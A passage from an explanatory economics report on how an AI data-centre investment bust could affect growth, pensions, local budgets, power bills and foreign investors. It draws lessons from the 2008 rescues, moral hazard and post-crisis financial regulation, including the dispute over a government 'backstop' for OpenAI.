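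The slowdowns after past investment booms were larger. Aldasoro and colleagues studied several of these booms, including Japanese commercial property in the 1980s, American technology in the 1990s and Australian mining in the 2000s. In the year after the booms ended, growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower than during them. The worst slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy. The study covers only a handful of cases, and some of the booms ended alongside other troubles, such as Japan's banking problems. Because of those troubles, the average overstates the effect of the lost investment alone, but an AI bust would probably bring other troubles too.

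Their comparison of size is already out of date. In January 2026 they described the rise in AI investment, at around 1 per cent of GDP, as similar to the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the technology boom of the 1990s. By Furman's count, spending on data centres and the computers inside them has since reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP. The longer the boom lasts, the larger the losses will be when it ends, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the railways, the interstate highways or the telecoms boom.

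The housing bust still did far more damage this way than a halt in data-centre spending would. Home construction fell by 4.3 per cent of GDP, and nearly all of that was work by American builders. If a quarter of today's data-centre spending goes to American producers, ending that spending entirely would remove about 0.6 per cent of GDP.

### Pensions, taxes and power bills

Many people own shares without thinking of themselves as investors. Suppose a 60-year-old has $200,000 in a retirement account, 60 per cent of it in shares. If shares fall by 25 per cent and stay down, the account loses $30,000. If they planned to withdraw 4 per cent a year in retirement, they would have $1,200 a year less to live on. A 30-year-old with the same savings has decades to wait for a recovery and can buy more shares at the lower prices.

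When share prices fall, a teacher or police officer with a guaranteed public pension doesn't bear the loss directly, because the employer has to make it up. If a state's $100 billion pension fund has half its money in shares, a 25 per cent fall in share prices costs it $12.5 billion. Replacing that over 20 years takes $625 million a year before interest, and the money has to come from taxpayers or from cuts to other services.

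State budgets also depend on share prices through income tax. California taxes capital gains and employees' stock options, and its revenue from them fell by roughly two-thirds in the two years after the dot-com crash. After 2008, state and local governments cut around 700,000 jobs, many of them in schools.

Loudoun County, in Virginia outside Washington, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, and in the mid-2020s they supplied over a third of its general revenue. The county taxes both the buildings and the equipment in them. Equipment is a fragile tax base because it loses value quickly. Suppose a county taxes servers at 4 per cent of their assessed value, which starts at half the purchase price and drops by 10 points of that price each year until it reaches a tenth. Servers that cost $1 billion would bring in $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. If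 their owners stopped replacing them, the county would lose 80 per cent of this revenue within four years, even if nobody went bankrupt. It would then have to cut services or raise taxes on homes.

Electricity customers could also lose. A utility that builds power stations and lines for new data centres normally recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If it spends $2 billion at 7 per cent interest, the cost is about $160 million a year for 30 years. If the data centres never open and the utility has a million other customers, each could owe $160 a year for equipment they don't need. Regulators have begun to guard against this. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centres in one large utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had reserved, whether or not they used it, for up to 12 years. Such a rule protects other customers only as long as the company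 that signed can pay. However, a bust would also leave more power for everyone else, and might lower bills in places where data centres have pushed prices up.

### Losses abroad

Imports protect American jobs from an AI bust by moving the loss abroad. Furman estimates that the extra spending on data centres includes imported equipment worth about 1 per cent of American GDP, so foreign suppliers would lose over $300 billion a year if that spending ended. Asian suppliers would bear much of that loss. Aldasoro and colleagues note that demand for semiconductors has been prominent in the Bank of Korea's recent growth forecasts, and that countries exporting copper and other raw materials have gained too. In some ways, a worker in a Taiwanese chip plant is more like an American builder in 2006 than anyone in Silicon Valley is.

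Foreigners owned about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, according to the US Treasury. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the IMF, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors over $15 trillion. The foreign loss would equal about a fifth of the yearly output of the rest of the world.

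A fall in American share prices could affect Norwegians who have never bought a share. Their government saves oil money in a fund that holds about 40 per cent of its assets in American shares, and it spends around 3 per cent of the fund each year on public services. If American shares fell by 25 per cent, the fund would shrink by about a tenth, and eventually so would the amount the government could draw from it.

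## Rescues, rules and the taxpayer

People who lost no job, home or savings in 2008 could still have lost money as taxpayers, because within a few weeks that autumn the US government and the Federal Reserve lent to, guaranteed or bought shares in most of the country's largest financial firms. They recovered nearly all the money. The recession did far more lasting damage to public budgets than the rescues did.

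### What the government promised, paid and got back

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages in 2008, with less than $2 of their own money behind every $100. On 7 September their regulator took control of both. The Treasury promised to put up to $100 billion into each company if its debts exceeded its assets, and received the right to 79.9 per cent of each company's shares. Ordinary shareholders lost almost all their money, but bondholders took no losses.

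Nine days later the Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion, also in return for 79.9 per cent of the company. The government eventually committed $182 billion to AIG. In November a vehicle financed by the Fed bought many of the CDOs that AIG had insured through swaps. The banks that had bought the swaps kept the collateral they already held and got the rest in cash, so they received the full $62 billion face value of securities worth less than half that in the market.

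In October Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. The Treasury had planned to buy mortgage securities, but it was hard to agree on a price for them, so it bought shares in banks instead, starting with nine of the largest. It later used TARP to help carmakers and homeowners too. The rescue also included guarantees for money market funds and bank debt, and the Fed's purchase of over $1 trillion of mortgage securities, according to a resolution by the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) that opposes any repeat for AI companies.

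| Programme | Promised | Paid out | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $400 billion by 2009 | $191 billion | $301 billion in dividends by 2019 |
| TARP | $700 billion | About $443 billion | All but about $31 billion |
| Federal Reserve emergency loans | No fixed total | Over $1 trillion outstanding at the peak | Everything, with interest |
| Guarantee of money market funds | Over $3 trillion of savings | Nothing | $1.2 billion in fees |
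| Guarantee of new bank debt | $346 billion at the peak | About $0.15 billion | Over $10 billion in fees |

The promises in the table add up to well over $4 trillion before counting the Fed's loans, which is why people often say the rescue cost trillions. Most of the promises were guarantees that nobody had to use. AIG's rescue, which is spread over the TARP and Federal Reserve rows, made the government about $23 billion. Banks also repaid more than they received from TARP, while rescuing the carmakers cost about $12 billion and aid to homeowners cost about $30 billion.

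A rescue loan can cost the taxpayer money even if the firm repays it in full. If the government lends a firm $100 for a year at 5 per cent when other lenders would charge 15 per cent, the promised $105 is worth only about $91 at the market rate, so the firm has received a gift of about $9. In 2019 the economist Deborah Lucas valued the rescues this way and put their direct cost at about $500 billion, or 3.5 per cent of GDP. Fannie and Freddie accounted for over $300 billion of that. The main beneficiaries were the lenders to the rescued firms.

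The recession cost the government much more. Federal revenue fell from $2.57 trillion in the 2007 budget year to $2.10 trillion in 2009, and the yearly deficit rose from $161 billion to $1.4 trillion. Federal debt held by the public doubled from 35 per cent of GDP in 2007 to 70 per cent in 2012. That increase was ten times Lucas's figure, though some of it had other causes, such as wars and earlier tax cuts. The rescue may even have saved public money by preventing a deeper recession. Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2015 that without the government's whole response, including the stimulus, unemployment would have peaked at nearly 16 per cent. Their estimate comes from modelling a hypothetical economy, so it calls for considerable caution.

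### A rescue that everyone expects

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Lenders who expect a rescue can take such risks years before anyone needs one.

Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 for a project that has a one in ten chance of failing and leaving nothing. Ignoring ordinary interest, a lender has to charge 11.1 per cent to break even. If the project pays $108 when it succeeds, the company can't afford the loan, which is the right outcome because the project returns only $97.20 on average.

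Now suppose lenders see a four-in-five chance that the government will repay the $100 if the project fails. They can break even by charging 2.2 per cent, so the company borrows and builds. On average, the company gains $5.20 and taxpayers lose $8. The $2.80 difference is wasted on a project that should not have gone ahead.

Fannie and Freddie are the clearest real example of an implicit government guarantee. Their securities carried a statement that the government did not guarantee them, but for decades investors lent to the companies at close to the government's own interest rate because they assumed it would step in, as it did in 2008.

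Moral hazard explains cheap lending before 2008 better than it explains the bad bets. Lehman's employees owned a large part of the firm, and the shareholders of AIG, Fannie and Freddie lost nearly everything, so a rescue offered little protection to the people making decisions. This evidence better fits Foote and colleagues' view that those people thought the mortgages were safe.

Refusing a rescue also does harm. When Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said he took moral hazard seriously. The government rescued AIG the next day. In calm times, officials want lenders to believe that no help will come, but once a panic starts, helping usually looks less harmful than refusing. Lenders know this, so it is hard for any government to convince them that it won't pay.

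### The rules written afterwards

Regulators responded by trying to make failures rarer and rescues harder. They started by limiting leverage. International rules had let a bank hold as little as $2 of common shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, counting safer assets at less than their full value. The minimum is now $7, including a buffer, and the largest banks need more. The Fed also runs yearly stress tests to estimate how much each big American bank would lose in a severe recession, and bases that bank's capital requirement partly on the result. Big banks must also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

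Other rules address AIG's part in the crisis. Most standard swaps on interest rates and on baskets of companies now pass through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both every day. It can find and cancel circular debts that no single firm could see in 2008. AIG's custom CDO swaps would have been hard to clear, but large firms now have to post collateral on most swaps like those too. AIG would have found the premiums much less attractive if it had needed to post collateral from the first day.

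The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 addressed the long chain between borrower and investor with a rule called risk retention, which generally requires a firm that turns loans into securities to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. A firm that kept 5 per cent of a $1 billion deal could lose up to $50 million if the loans went bad. New Century, by contrast, could sell a bad mortgage at a profit within weeks. The rule exempts many of the safest home loans.

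Dodd-Frank also stopped the Fed from lending to a single failing company, as it did with AIG. An emergency programme must now be open to a broad group of solvent borrowers and have the Treasury secretary's approval. These limits are weaker than they look, because Congress can change them in a week. In 2020 Congress gave the Treasury money to back Fed programmes that could buy up to $750 billion of company debt. The Fed bought only about $14 billion, because the announcement was enough to get investors buying again.

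### Why lending moved to private credit

Stricter bank rules pushed some lending out of banks. A bank might need $10 of capital to lend $100 to a mid-sized company. If a private credit fund makes the loan instead and borrows half the money from the bank, the bank has a senior claim, so the rules may count its $50 loan at a fifth of its value. The bank then needs only $1 of capital, or 2 cents per dollar lent instead of 10. Banks therefore often prefer to lend to these funds rather than compete with them.

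In 2013, American regulators told banks to make fewer loans to companies already deep in debt. The economists Sooyeon Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that the biggest banks cut back and that other lenders took over much of the business, borrowing more from banks to do it. According to the Bank of England, private equity and private credit together have grown from about $3 trillion to $11 trillion worldwide in a decade. Bank rules contributed to that growth, as did low interest rates and pension funds looking for higher returns.

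The move of lending from banks to private credit funds probably made finance safer in one respect, since the funds' low leverage and patient investors make them less fragile than banks. But bank supervisors can examine a bank's loans one by one, and they can't do this with a fund's. If the loans to AI companies are bad, regulators will probably find out later than if banks had made them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's "backstop"

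On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a public event that the government could provide a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). According to Storyboard18, she said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let the company borrow more against its equipment. With a federal guarantee, the cautious lender in the earlier example could lend $90 against $100 of chips instead of $54, without worrying about the chips.

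People immediately asked why taxpayers should take that risk. Friar wrote that night that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, adding, "If one fails, others will take its place", as The Blaze reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Officials then told reporters that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

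Senator Elizabeth Warren was unconvinced. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had already asked the government in writing for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees, and suggested that it might be entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to help it. Altman answered that the company had discussed guarantees only for chip factories. The distinction is real, but a guarantee for a factory whose main customer is OpenAI would help OpenAI too. By late January the White House had not replied to Warren, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

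The government has since moved closer to the AI companies without promising to rescue them. In June 2026 Trump said that it might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In the autumn Trump told TIME that he "might" take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

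A gift of shares to the public is nearly the reverse of a bailout, because the public would receive something and owe nothing. By contrast, the government took shares in AIG and Fannie Mae in exchange for rescuing them. But a government that already owned $50 billion of an AI lab would have an extra reason to rescue it if it got into trouble, and lenders would know that.

Some critics think a rescue has already begun. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and protection from competition. Their examples of covert bailouts are a bill the Senate passed in November that would ease the building of data centres, and a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity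 incidents. This stretches the word "bailout" a long way. Faster permits don't repay anyone's loan, and they would make the bust bigger if AI companies are overbuilding.

### Would the government let an AI company fail?

Those who expect a rescue argue that AI is a strategic asset. Friar said the government sees it as one, and in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly for that reason. Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology has no equivalent of a too-big-to-fail bank, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is right that a lab has no depositors who could run, but General Motors had none either, and the government put about $50 billion into it because of the jobs and suppliers that depended on it.

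Sacks's point about replacements is strong if one lab fails because of its own mistakes. Its customers could switch to a rival within minutes, and its engineers could find new jobs in a week. His point is much weaker if investors stop funding all the labs at once, because the rivals would be in trouble too.

Even then, bankruptcy needn't destroy much. Suppose a data centre cost $1 billion and its owners need a return of 8 per cent, or $80 million a year after costs. If they go bankrupt and a new owner buys it for $400 million, the same return takes only $32 million a year, so the new owner can charge less and stay open. Chicago Booth makes the same point about the fibre networks of the late 1990s, many of which outlasted their original financing. Chips are a harder case because they lose value during legal proceedings, though courts usually let a bankrupt business keep running.

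The government could preserve whatever is strategically important about a lab by acting as its customer of last resort or arranging its sale to a stronger company, without protecting shareholders or lenders. When the government rescued GM, the old shareholders got almost nothing, but the company kept making cars.

Lenders to the weaker AI companies don't seem to expect a rescue. If they did, they would not demand a 15 per cent return from CoreWeave.

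Public money would more likely go to whoever had lent to AI companies. Chicago Booth's stress test estimates that a severe shock would cause $60 billion to $140 billion of credit losses, falling first on private credit funds and, through them, on pension plans, endowments and insurers owned by private equity firms. The 2008 rescue is a poor guide here because TARP bought shares in banks, and few of these holders have shares to buy. Insurers are the most likely exception. If a life insurer fails, state schemes protect its policyholders up to a limit and charge the other insurers, which in many states can deduct the cost from their taxes.

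Casar's resolution would commit the House to opposing special help for insolvent AI companies, which would instead go through ordinary bankruptcy while the government supports workers and retirees. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, the conservative columnist Bolt (2026) urges Republicans to agree. The resolution would not be binding, but Democrats take control of the House in January.

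The riskier part of the resolution is that it also opposes emergency Fed loans and debt guarantees meant to rescue financial firms with exposure to AI. Refusing this help is sensible when a lender is insolvent. In a panic, however, nobody can quickly tell an insolvent lender from one that is merely short of cash, and refusing both could cause the damage to outsiders that the resolution is meant to prevent.

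Taxpayers would lose money even if the government rescued nobody. If a $10 trillion fall in shares cut output by 1 per cent, federal taxes, which are about 17 per cent of GDP, would fall by around $50 billion a year. Two years of lost revenue would equal the middle of Chicago Booth's range for total credit losses. Federal debt is about 100 per cent of GDP, nearly three times the 2007 ratio. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt around the world is reducing governments' capacity to respond to the next shock.

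### Measures under way in late 2026

Regulators are now working on several links of the 2008 chain, and in the United States some of the work consists of loosening them.

**Hidden debts.** After 2008, American accountants changed the test for which vehicles a company must count as its own, and banks had to bring hundreds of billions of dollars back onto their books. The old test depended mostly on who would bear the losses, while the new one also considers who directs the vehicle's main activities. Under the old test, Meta might well have had to include Hyperion on its books, because it has guaranteed so much of the site's value. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) describes gaps in the data on private markets as particularly acute and calls for more data sharing across borders. So far, such calls seem to have produced no general rule requiring AI companies to publish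 the terms of their guarantees.

**Selling on the risk.** On 29 July staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed that certain bonds backed by data centres fall outside the rules for asset-backed securities. The sellers of these bonds therefore don't have to keep 5 per cent of the risk, file reports on outside checks of the assets or obey a ban on betting against their own deals. The law firm Dechert explains that the rules cover assets that turn into cash by themselves within a fixed time, as a mortgage does when the borrower repays it. A building doesn't, and its income depends on how well somebody runs it.

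Dechert plays down the legal novelty, since lawyers had used this argument for years, but finds it striking that the staff answered in six days. The owner of a data centre usually has some of its own money at stake, which it would lose before the bondholders lost theirs, so it is not in New Century's position. Oddly, though, the reasoning makes a data centre with one long lease to Microsoft more likely to fall under the rules than one whose manager has to keep finding new customers, although the second is the riskier investment.

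**Fire sales.** The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) tests how 46 banks, insurers, pension funds and fund managers would react to the same shock. Shares fall 35 per cent, inflation reaches 7 per cent and the British economy shrinks by 4 per cent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). An ordinary stress test checks whether each firm would survive, while this one can also reveal plans that work separately but not together. If ten funds each plan to raise $2 billion by selling bonds, and buyers have only $8 billion to spend, each plan looks sound on its own but together the funds fall $12 billion short.

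The Bank can't compel private funds to take part in the exercise, because it doesn't regulate them (PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets*). The test's shock begins with a geopolitical crisis that disrupts supplies, whereas an AI bust would probably lower inflation. The final report is due in early 2027, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, rejected a House of Lords committee's request to go faster (City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*). In October the Bank was considering a separate test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

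The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, recommended in July 2025 that countries consider tools to limit borrowing outside banks, such as minimum haircuts on repo loans and direct limits on some funds' leverage. Minimum haircuts would have mattered in early 2007, when a strong bank could borrow the full price of a CDO tranche. The Board can't force any country to act, and its proposals suit hedge funds better than data-centre vehicles, which mostly borrow for years at a time.

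**Bank leverage.** In November 2025 American regulators relaxed a rule that limits the largest banks' total borrowing regardless of how safe their assets are. They expected the change to cut required capital by over $200 billion at the banks' main subsidiaries, but by only $13 billion at the parent groups. One aim was to let banks hold more government bonds, which could help in a sell-off by hedge funds. The following month two of the regulators withdrew the 2013 guidance on lending to indebted companies. That may bring some private credit back into banks, where supervisors could see it, but insured deposits would then fund more of the loans.
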